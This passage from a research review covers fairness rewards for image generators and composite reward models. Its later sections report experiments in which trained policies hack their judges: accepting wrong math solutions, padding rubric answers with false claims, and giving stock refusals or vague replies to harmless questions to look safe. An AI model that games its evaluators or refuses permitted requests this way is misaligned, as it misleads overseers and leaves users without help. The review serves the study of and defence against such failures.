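| Aesthetics score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Aesthetics advantage | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If the training program normalizes each judge's scores separately, as GDPO does, and weights them equally, the two judges' scores cancel exactly, even if the aesthetics judge rates the men only 0.01 higher.

When the raw scores are added instead, the fairness reward grows with the imbalance while the aesthetics gap stays at 0.2, so training settles where the two are equal. In large groups, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the original model, equal weights lead to 52.5% men, and giving fairness a tenth of the weight of aesthetics leads to 73%.

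### Fair-GRPO

Chen and colleagues used this reward to train two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Three classifiers label each face by apparent gender (two categories), age (three) and race (Asian, Black, Indian, White or Others). The method, called Fair-GRPO, calculates a reward for each attribute and adds the three with equal weights. It has no judge for fidelity or aesthetics. Only the drift penalty protects image quality, so the experiment does not test the conflict in the table above.

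The classifiers were trained on about 120,000 pictures of faces, including about 20,000 generated ones. On 518 generated faces, their accuracy was 97.9% for gender, 95.4% for age and 92.3% for race.

The team measured fairness with an entropy-based index that is 0 if everyone is in one category and 1 if the shares are equal. A split of seven to one scores 0.54. The index multiplies the results for gender, age and race and then takes a root, so good balance on one attribute cannot fully offset poor balance on another. It also combines results for neutral prompts with a near-worst result for nine loaded descriptions, such as "successful" and "aggressive".

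| Measure | SD 3.5 before | SD 3.5 after | SD 1.5 before | SD 1.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness index | 0.521 | 0.677 | 0.655 | 0.788 |
| CLIPScore (fidelity) | 0.229 | 0.232 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| PickScore | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.208 | 0.207 |
| Aesthetics | 5.79 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 5.76 |
| FID (distance from real photographs; lower is better) | 143 | 135 | 165 | 135 |

FID improved, but image quality otherwise hardly changed. The real photographs used to compute FID came from the varied set of faces used to train the classifiers, so a more varied mix of people in the generated images may have improved FID by itself. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the face dataset raised the fairness index to 0.619 but lowered the aesthetics score to 5.34.

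The gains were uneven. The combined score for the three attributes rose from 0.26 to 0.60 for "aggressive" but fell from 0.53 to 0.46 for "successful". The gender scores for "successful" imply that the larger gender's share grew from about 92% to 94.5%.

To test for reward hacking, Chen and colleagues tracked the fairness index on separate prompts during training. The index rose steadily along with the reward, to about 0.67, and they concluded that the policy had not hacked the reward. But the same classifiers produced both the index and the reward, so the test could not have detected pictures that the classifiers mislabel. It is still good evidence that the improvement carried over to new prompts.

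### Rewarding coverage instead of counts

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, reward a set of pictures for containing a clear example of each category. Their method, MultiMaxPO, uses a classifier that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for every category:

value of a set = Σ over categories of the highest score that any picture in the set receives

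Each picture's credit is how much the set's value would fall without it. Suppose each man's picture in the doctor example scores 0.95 for "man" and 0.05 for "woman", and the woman's picture scores the reverse. The set's value is 1.90. Without the woman's picture it would be 1.00, so her picture gets a credit of 0.90. Removing any one man's picture doesn't change the value, so each of those pictures gets zero. In practice, the training program averages these credits over many smaller sets and puts the categories on a common scale before adding them.

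Covering every category is a slightly different goal from matching a target distribution. With equal weights and clear-cut categories, equal shares give the highest expected value, because rare categories are the most likely to be missing. But a generator that draws 75% men already includes both genders in 90% of sets of eight, so it would gain little by moving to equal shares. The incentive to equalize shares is stronger with smaller sets, and Onoda and colleagues used sets with only as many pictures as there were categories. MultiMaxPO is also less convenient for unequal targets. A developer can give some categories more weight, but the resulting shares depend on set size.

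The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 neutral prompts for a person's face, using CLIP as the classifier. They then generated 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations. They compared MultiMaxPO with their own version of Fair-GRPO's count-based reward. The fairness score in the table is 1 for equal shares and 0 if everyone is in one category (a split of seven to one scores 0.25). The labels come from FairFace, a classifier not used in training, and each column comes from separately trained models.

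| Training | Race | Race and gender combined | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.530 | 0.823 |
| Count-based reward | 0.561 | 0.592 | 0.600 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.808 |

The share of faces that FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%, while the share labelled Black rose only from 3% to 8%. Scores for aesthetics and fidelity rose slightly. MultiMaxPO also ranked first on race and on race and gender combined under two other evaluators, one of them the CLIP classifier used in training. These results are stronger evidence than HoloFair's test, though they still rely on automatic labels.

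The comparison may be unfair to Fair-GRPO because the count-based version used CLIP to put each face in a single category, and CLIP was less accurate than Chen and colleagues' classifiers. Onoda and colleagues argue that single labels discard partial evidence for rare groups, but replacing them with graded scores did not help the count-based reward.

The worse gender balance probably has another cause: a fairness reward that reduces a bias toward one gender can increase a bias toward the other on different prompts. The team found this when they repeated the experiment on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, which drew 91% women for a sample of the neutral training prompts but 65% men for the occupations. Training with the count-based reward on the neutral prompts raised the share of men in the occupations to 71%. When the team trained on other occupations instead, the gender score rose from 0.705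 to 0.762 with the count-based reward and to 0.795 with MultiMaxPO.

The scores also pool all 200 occupations, so biases would partly cancel if a generator drew every doctor as a White man and every nurse as an Asian woman. After MultiMaxPO training for race, the 16 pictures for an occupation included 3.7 of the five racial groups on average, up from 3.3. All five appeared for 19% of occupations, but the figure would be about 86% if the generator drew each group equally often. So the improvement within a typical occupation was much smaller than the rise in the pooled score from 0.494 to 0.771 suggests.

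### When the classifier is wrong

A fairness reward trains the policy towards the classifier's labels, so the classifier's errors become part of the target. In a test on photographs, the CLIP classifier labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. If a generator drew only White people, CLIP might therefore label about 42% of them as Latino, and training would do less to make the generator draw Latino people.

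Even a small bias in the classifier changes the result. If it labels one woman in ten as a man but labels every man correctly, the labels will be balanced when 55.6% of the people are women. The policy could also balance the labels by drawing only the kinds of women that the classifier recognizes, perhaps those with long hair and make-up. MultiMaxPO might encourage this, because it gives the most credit to the highest-scoring example of each category.

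A slight sign of such overfitting appeared when Onoda and colleagues increased the set size from five to 13. The fairness score rose from 0.664 to 0.703 according to CLIP but fell from 0.773 to 0.759 according to FairFace. These were single runs, so the fall may be due to chance. In the main experiment, the score still rose, from 0.284 to 0.695, on pictures where all three evaluators agreed about race.

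### Whether to classify race and gender at all

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue against reading race from pictures because racial categories are social, vary with context, and can't be reliably determined from appearance alone. They instead measure skin tone, which is visible in the picture. Gender classifiers with two categories leave out non-binary people. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that others could misuse demographic classifiers.

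Without some classification, a developer cannot detect that every generated doctor looks like a White man, let alone correct it. Onoda and colleagues treat their labels as estimates of how a person appears, not of identity, which is reasonable for pictures of people who do not exist. Skin tone also has drawbacks, because it is sensitive to lighting and may not distinguish an East Asian face from a White one. It is the better measure for a developer worried about colourism, but it would miss many racial stereotypes.

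### Which mix to aim for

Both training experiments aimed for equal shares, a target that requires no data about the world and directly counters stereotypes. Nizam and Davis generated portraits for ten high-status and ten low-status occupations. The two darkest of six skin types made up less than 2% of the faces for the high-status occupations and over 48% for the low-status ones.

Equal shares still depend on the choice of categories. FairFace has seven racial categories, so East Asian and Southeast Asian would together receive 29% of the pictures. Chen and colleagues merged these two into one category, which receives 20%. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) objects that fixed demographic templates ignore cultural context, and equal shares of five racial groups would indeed look strange in pictures of a village clinic in Japan.

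An alternative is to match real statistics, such as the proportion of women among doctors. This suits a user who wants a realistic picture of a profession, but it reproduces the effects of past exclusion, and the figures differ by country. Even accurate statistics can be poor targets. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis rejected arrest records because the records partly reflect how the police work, and used equal shares of skin types instead.

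*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image generators typically exaggerate real imbalances. Training toward either target would therefore often start by reducing the majority's share, but the final share would differ between the two.

Nizam and Davis let users choose the target, and their system rewrites prompts to produce the requested mix. This makes the choice visible, though they accept that a user could choose a biased target. Letting users choose is harder in training, where one target affects everyone who uses the model. Chen and colleagues give a reward formula for any target, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the target number of pictures in a category to the actual number. With a target of six men and two women, the woman in the earlier example would receive +0.69 and each man −0.15. They trained only towards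 equal shares, so the formula remains untested with unequal targets.

### Prompts that specify or imply a group

For the prompt "a male doctor at work", all eight pictures should show men. If the policy drew one woman by mistake, the count-based reward would score that picture highest. This is a strong reason to exempt any attribute the prompt specifies and count only the others. Both teams trained on prompts that left gender and race open, so their results do not show how well an exemption would work.

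Prompts that only imply a group are harder. "A medieval Japanese emperor" mentions neither race nor gender, but equal shares would be wrong for both. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their target does not suit such prompts. A rule that exempts only prompts with explicit group words is easy to check, but it would still apply equal shares to the emperor. A broader exemption would cover him, but someone could also use it to excuse a stereotype, for example by claiming that "successful" implies a man. The developer has to decide which implications count before training, because the reward cannot distinguish historical context from prejudice.

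### Fairness in text

Fairness in text can also concern the mix across many outputs. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined about 23,800 stories about animals whose gender the prompts did not specify. Feminine characters appeared in 2.2% of the stories and masculine ones in 40.6%.

The closest training method for text is *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026). In its simplest form, the reward is a category's target share minus its actual share in the group, which would give the seven men −0.375 each and the woman +0.375. The team used it to control which human or programming language a model answered in and did not test it on demographic groups.

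Other researchers define fairness as treating people alike. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between groups. The judge contributed to this by scoring the same answer higher when the prompt described a White or male person.

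The fairness reward penalizes the gap between the average scores of the two sets of answers. In one version, the program swaps the demographic words in one set so that the judge can score both under the same prompt. These methods reduced the differences without lowering overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

A judge can also check each answer separately for prejudice, as in *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026). Training a small language model with such a judge roughly halved its average toxicity score on a benchmark of open-ended writing, from 0.029 to 0.014. The training also led the model to write "the activist" when asked to fill a blank with "he/she". Reddy and colleagues count this as desirable, although a fidelity judge would mark it down for disregarding the instruction.

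## Training experiments in which the policy exploits its judges

Splitting a reward among separate judges could make reward hacking harder, because an output that one judge overrates may score badly with another. But each added judge has its own errors, and under a weighted sum the policy can raise its reward by exploiting the most vulnerable judge.

### How much of each reward is useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first study of this problem with a composite reward. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One judge, METEOR, scored how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other, a classifier, scored whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

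They first trained policies on one score at a time, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. To estimate true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety. In both cases this average rose and then fell while the training score kept rising.

They fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both training scores, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the turning points they had found for each score separately. They attributed the shift to correlation between the scores, since a policy that raises one also changes the other. But they studied only one pair of judges and did not vary the correlation, so they could not show how its strength affects the shift.

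Next, they used constraints to stop each score at its turning point. Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both scores at their targets:

combined advantage = (2 − w₁ − w₂)A₀ + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

Here A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the original model, and A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the two scores. The weights w₁ and w₂ lie between −1 and 1. Each weight rises while its score is below the target and falls while the score is above it. Suppose both weights start at 0.8, which leaves a weight of 0.4 on staying close. If the intent score then rises above the target and its weight falls to −0.3, the weight on staying close becomes 1.5 and training starts to lower the intent score, so the policy no longer gains by exploiting the intent judge.

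Another version required each score to reach at least its target, so the weights never became negative. The intent score drifted past its target, and the final evaluation score was slightly lower. Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights when each method had a tuning budget of ten runs. Targets taken from the joint peak worked better than targets taken from the two separate turning points.

The method depends on a good outside measure of quality. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and Moskovitz and colleagues needed the evaluation score to find the right ones. They used the same score to measure success, so the experiment does not show that people would have preferred the replies.

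### Answers that only look safe

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether adding more checks to a reward reduces hacking. They used GRPO to train vision-language models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Each model trained on one of three rewards:

- The outcome-only reward looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky question, a refusal earns 3 points and an answer loses 3. On a harmless question, an answer earns 1.5 points and a refusal loses 1.5.
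- The answer-aware reward gives fewer points for refusing or answering correctly, and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward keeps all of that and adds up to 0.75 points for naming things on a list of what the picture shows. It subtracts up to 1.6 points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

All three also subtract 0.01 points per word and penalize repetition. The later rewards therefore contain more judges, although the added ones are simple rules rather than learned models.

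Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that had no part in these rewards, evaluated the results using the picture, the question, the risk label, the reference answer and the trained model's answer. It counted an answer as hacked if the answer ignored the question, refused unnecessarily, collapsed into a stock refusal, was too cautious to be useful, or aimed to look safe instead of being correct. Under its instructions, not every refusal counted as hacking. The table shows the percentage of hacked answers for each model size, in billions of parameters, on questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

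| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Checking the answer against a reference reduced hacking a good deal, though the points for refusing changed at the same time. Adding the evidence check made hacking more common at all four sizes. Each increase was only about 7 to 11 of the 320 test questions, so any one could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four. The check was also easy to exploit. The lists averaged 19 items, and because the formula uses a square root, naming a single item earned about 0.17 points, nearly a quarter of the maximum.

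Including ambiguous questions made the problem worse, raising the 2B model's rate to 48.1%. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it.

If a user shows the model a kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it, the reply "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" looks safe but is useless. Yao and colleagues count this refusal as hacking. That label is rather broad, because all three rewards penalize refusing a harmless question. The policy may instead have overgeneralized from risky questions, where more points are at stake. A short, vague answer is a clearer case of exploitation, because under the outcome-only reward, cutting an answer from 100 words to 10 gains 0.9 points even if it removes everything useful.

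Yao and colleagues therefore also calculated the hacking rate among answers that earned a higher training reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. For example, if 40 of 100 answers are hacked, and 25 of those 40 are among the 50 answers with a higher reward, the overall rate is 40% and the rate among higher-reward answers is 50%. The rate among higher-reward answers exceeded the overall rate for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, so increases in reward went disproportionately to hacked answers.

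The researchers conclude that training created new failures. Their measure does not quite establish this, because it doesn't check whether the starting model's answer was already hacked. A direct comparison of the answers is better evidence. The 32B model's answers were worse than the starting model's on 54.9% of questions with the outcome-only reward and on 26.4% with the answer-aware reward. With the answer-aware reward, average quality also rose at every model size.

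### Whether a stronger judge is enough

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether a policy's ability to exploit its judge depends more on the gap in capability between them than on the judge's own accuracy. Wang used GRPO to train two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each run had a single judge, which saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

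The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
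|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

When Wang instead rewarded this policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy stayed at 32%. The judges therefore explain the large falls in accuracy, but not the lack of improvement. For the larger policy, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while none of the judges produced a detectable gain.

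Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, more accurate judges ended up accepting fewer additional wrong solutions (correlation −0.69, 95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the capability gap and additional wrong solutions accepted was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. In one comparison that Wang chose in advance, the policy exploited its judge sooner in the pairing with the larger gap. The smaller policy took about 26 steps to move the 3B Qwen judge halfway from its initial error rate to accepting every wrong solution, while the larger policy took about 90 steps with the 7B judge.

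Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The judge was at least as large as the policy in 11 of them, and in the other it solved problems about as well as the policy. The results therefore provide little evidence about a policy that is clearly more capable than its judge.

Wang also gave some of the accepted wrong solutions to the 3B Llama judge, which those runs had not used. Solutions that exploited the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely misled the Llama judge more than ordinary wrong solutions did, but those that exploited the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. A second judge from another family might therefore catch many exploits of a weak judge but fewer of a strong one. A policy trained against both judges could still find wrong solutions that both accept.

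### The case for more dimensions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that using several scores makes reward hacking harder because a policy has to do well on all of them. For example, it cannot reach the highest total by improving helpfulness while ignoring verbosity.

Their method, SMORM, trains one network with two sets of outputs. One output is an overall score, which the network learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The others score attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which it learns from numerical ratings. Training minimizes the sum of two averages, each over its own dataset:

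loss = average of −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer) + average of Σₖ (predicted scoreₖ − ratingₖ)²

Here σ is the logistic function and k runs over the attributes.

Zhang and colleagues first averaged the scores of two separate networks, a preference model and an attribute model. They used prompts unlike those in the judges' training data and measured true quality with a larger reward model. Quality rose steadily during reinforcement learning. But when they used the average score to pick the best of up to 405 answers, it did worse than the preference model alone, because the attribute model was weak. A joint network did better than the separate ones in both tests.

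The jointly trained reward model was also more accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With a two-billion-parameter model and the smaller of two datasets, joint training raised the accuracy of the overall score from 64.2% to 71.0%, while an ensemble of three ordinary preference models reached 65.2%. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of the averaged attribute scores rose from 66.0% to 79.9%.

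However, policies trained on the overall score alone did about as well as policies trained on the average of all the outputs. The attribute ratings had improved the judge, but including the attribute scores in the reward added little. Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees that the average attribute score is above some minimum. But one attribute score can still be low when the average is high, and the guarantee covers the network's predictions, not true quality. These results support training a judge on several dimensions more than they support giving the policy a separate judge for each one.

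### Observed: the weakest judge

In experiments, policies have exploited weak judges and qualities that no judge scores. The claim that policies also exploit veto thresholds and gates is so far an inference from how those rules work.

Under a weighted sum, a policy is likely to exploit a weak judge if raising its score is easier than improving the output. The evidence check that Yao and colleagues added is one example, and PG-OT dropped two weak judges after they damaged its pictures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar problem with rubrics, where an answer can miss a critical requirement and make up the points on easier ones. One remedy it discusses is to group requirements and give credit only if an answer meets all those in the group.

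Better judges are the most direct defence against hacking. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues used a large vision-language model for the evidence check instead of word lists. Adding this check reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the task was different, and they used the same model to measure hacking, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence because they changed only the judge. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, and either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B scored each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, three newer models checked the requirements that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical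 questions with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Both judges made similar proportions of each kind of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. Combining them in an ensemble might therefore leave many mistakes uncorrected.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three newer models' scores peaked. The training judge's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

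Another defence is to reward the policy less often for exploiting each weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the requirements at each training step. All answers in a GRPO group were scored on the same requirements, so their scores remained comparable. For an eight-billion-parameter model, leaving out half the requirements raised the average score a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones.

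Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping similar requirements together worked better than dropping them independently. If the program independently drops each of two equivalent requirements half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to requirements on which the answers in a group still differ. It did worse than ordinary training, averaging 27.0% on medical questions. SAW may have the same problem, because it also favours scores that still vary. But a single judge graded every requirement in these experiments, so they do not show whether dropping whole judges from a panel would help.

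### Observed: qualities that no judge covers

Even when the judges are accurate, training can worsen a quality that none of them scores. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this with the medical model trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores. The three newer models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

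The rubrics had many requirements, but about 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on avoiding faults or getting facts right. During training, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This suggests that the weighting caused the change but does not prove it, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on a rubric with a different balance.

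The obvious defence is to add a judge for the missing quality. The best evidence that this works comes from CogEvol, where training on screenshots broke the policy's educational games and adding a browser test made them work. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding requirements that penalize specific faults, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

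Developers can add judges only for problems they have noticed. An overall comparison with the original model, kept out of the reward, can show that the policy is getting worse in a way nobody has identified. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison without the rubric did this, although it relied on language models that may have been biased.

### Inferred: outputs just above a veto threshold

A hard veto treats a narrow pass and a comfortable pass alike. If gorier hospital scenes match a prompt better, the highest reward goes to the goriest picture that still passes. Training then moves the policy towards the threshold, where even small errors by the safety judge change whether a picture passes.

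Suppose pictures need a safety score of 0.4 to pass, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A picture with a true safety of 0.35 has a 31% chance of passing. In a group of eight such pictures, the chance that at least one passes is 95%, and GRPO then reinforces any that pass.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 would cut these chances to 7% and 42%. The stricter threshold would also reject more of the acceptable pictures, and a policy could still learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. The evidence for this defence comes from arithmetic rather than a training experiment.

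The Jev experiments provide some support for continuing to reward safety above the threshold. Rounding the safety score to 0 or 1 let more harm through, while using the unrounded score reduced harm. However, that reward had only one dimension, and a panel of judges would also need a weight for safety above the threshold.

### Inferred: gates that read the output

Both gates in Tong and colleagues' MJ-VIDEO take the video as well as the prompt as input, so a video could in principle change the weights used to score it, both between aspects and within one.

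The last stage of training, on overall preferences, could contribute to this. The gates can help give the preferred video a higher total by giving more weight to its strengths. The weights would then contain a judgment of quality that an audit of the separate scores would miss.

Setting the weights from the prompt alone would remove this vulnerability. This follows from the formula and needs no experiment. But if a harmless prompt unexpectedly produced a violent video, the gate could not give safety more weight.

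As a compromise, developers could average the gate's weights over all the videos in a group and score each video with that average. In a group of eight, each video would contribute only an eighth of the average, and any change it caused would apply equally to the others. Developers could also rescore videos from late in training with the weights from early in training. If much of the rise in reward disappeared, that part came from changes in the weights, not from better scores. Both ideas still need testing in a training run.

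## Tests of disagreement as a warning of error

Disagreement between judges is an attractive warning sign because measuring it requires no human labels, but it misses errors that all the judges share. Some researchers have tested whether judges disagree more on the outputs they get wrong, and others have tested whether a policy does less reward hacking when training takes disagreement into account. Nearly all of them used ensembles, in which every judge scores the same quality. Their results only partly apply to a specialist panel, where some disagreement comes from real trade-offs between qualities.

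### The first experiments

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained an ensemble of reward models on different random resamples of the same preference data. They used the ensemble's uncertainty to choose which further examples to learn from. According to Afrin and Shihab, who review this early work, this did no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to the similarity of the reward models, which all came from one language model. Specialist judges built on one base model could have the same problem. They would also disagree when a response does well on one dimension at the expense of another, so their disagreement would probably be an even worse guide to error.

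Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, lowered the reward when the judges disagreed. They compared the average score with two more cautious rules, the minimum score and the average minus a penalty for variance. The cautious rules substantially reduced over-optimization, in which the judges' scores keep rising while true quality falls. They helped most when the preference data contained wrong labels.

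Suppose three fidelity judges give one picture of a nurse 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and all give another 0.55. The first picture has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.55. Both cautious rules favour the second, which has the higher minimum (0.55 against 0.2) and the higher average after subtracting the variance (0.55 against 0.52).

In a specialist panel, the same formulas have a different meaning. Taking the minimum bases the reward on the weakest dimension, which may be a sensible policy but does not measure uncertainty about the scores. A variance penalty can even lower the reward when the output improves. Suppose a picture scores 0.8 for fidelity and 0.2 for aesthetics, and the reward is the average minus twice the variance. Raising fidelity to 0.9 lowers the reward from 0.32 to about 0.31 because the two scores are further apart.

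Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models which perform similarly on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently once training has changed the policy. Ensembles were more reliable when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, all the members shared some errors, which the policies exploited. This is a reason to find out which base model each judge on a specialist panel started from. But where a dimension has only one judge, separate pretraining would not provide a second opinion on it.

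### When nine judges agree

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* directly tests whether disagreement predicts mistakes. Nine language models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

| Verdict of the nine judges | Pairs | Majority correct | Majority wrong |
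|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 319 | 90.9% | about 29 pairs |
| Split | 681 | 63.1% | about 251 pairs |

Disagreement did warn of error here. A developer who checked every split verdict would catch about 90% of the majority's mistakes, but would have to check more than two-thirds of the data. Checking the same number of pairs at random would catch 68%.

Checking for disagreement also misses more mistakes than it would if the judges' errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about once in 11 times, rather than about once in 5,000.

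Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39 for models from different companies and 0.44 for models from the same one. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. On a second set of sentence pairs, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%, although a developer would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

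All nine judges answered the same question about fixed examples, so no policy was being trained to exploit their mistakes. In a panel of four specialists, four high scores provide only one vote on each dimension, which gives less assurance about that dimension than nine votes on the same question. Kohli leaves open whether fine-tuning judges as specialists would make their errors less alike.

### Choosing among 32 answers

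Selecting the highest-scoring output tests judges harder than fixed examples do. To measure the effect, Afrin and Shihab had a small language model generate up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, with five reward models as judges. They tested all 31 combinations of the judges, from single judges to the full set, which separates the effect of the number of judges from that of the particular judges used.

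They kept 120 problems for the final test. Of these, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The table shows how often each rule picked a correct answer. Every row except the first uses all five judges.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates quality from hidden factors behind the scores | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
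| Minimum | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |

None of the rules was reliably better than the plain average. For the weights in the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two fewer problems than the average to five more.

Using all five judges did help: it selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, averaged over the five (interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of the selected answers by 0.107 less on the common score scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). However, the generator was very weak. Only 3% of its answers were correct, so the selection rules had few chances to differ, and a better generator might reveal differences between them.

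An earlier audit by the same researchers used two generators and measured quality with a separate reward model. An ensemble of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Using four judges instead of one reduced overstatement by 33% and 46% for the two generators, but narrowed the quality gap between the selected answer and the best available one by only 10% and 16%. The audit compared just one judge with one set of four, so the choice of judges may explain part of the change.

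The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models held out of the ensemble as references. The correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an answer to an open-ended prompt may count as an error under one reference and a success under the other. Aesthetics has no answer key either, so a test of aesthetics judges would face the same difficulty unless people rated the pictures.

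The mathematics test applies to several judges of one dimension, such as five fidelity judges. It provides no evidence about a gap between a fidelity score and a safety score.

### Judges that estimate their own uncertainty

A judge can also report how unsure it is, which lets a developer look for doubtful scores within one dimension without comparing it with another. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of doing this:

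- an ensemble of small networks that all read the output of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of lightweight adapters, each of which changes the whole language model slightly
- repeated scoring with random parts of the network switched off
- a statistical estimate of how unfamiliar an answer is, given the training data

Each method gives every answer a range of plausible scores. When the ranges for two answers don't overlap, the judge counts as confident about which is better. The comparison used a score that rises with confident correct choices and falls with confident mistakes:

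score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the shares of correct and wrong choices, and CT and CF are the shares that are also confident. Suppose a judge makes 100 choices and gets 80 right. If it is never confident, it scores 0, and if it is always confident, it scores 0.40. If it is confident in 50 of its 80 correct choices but only 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.46.

The fourth method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did considerably better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Most earlier studies had started from a general language model instead. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

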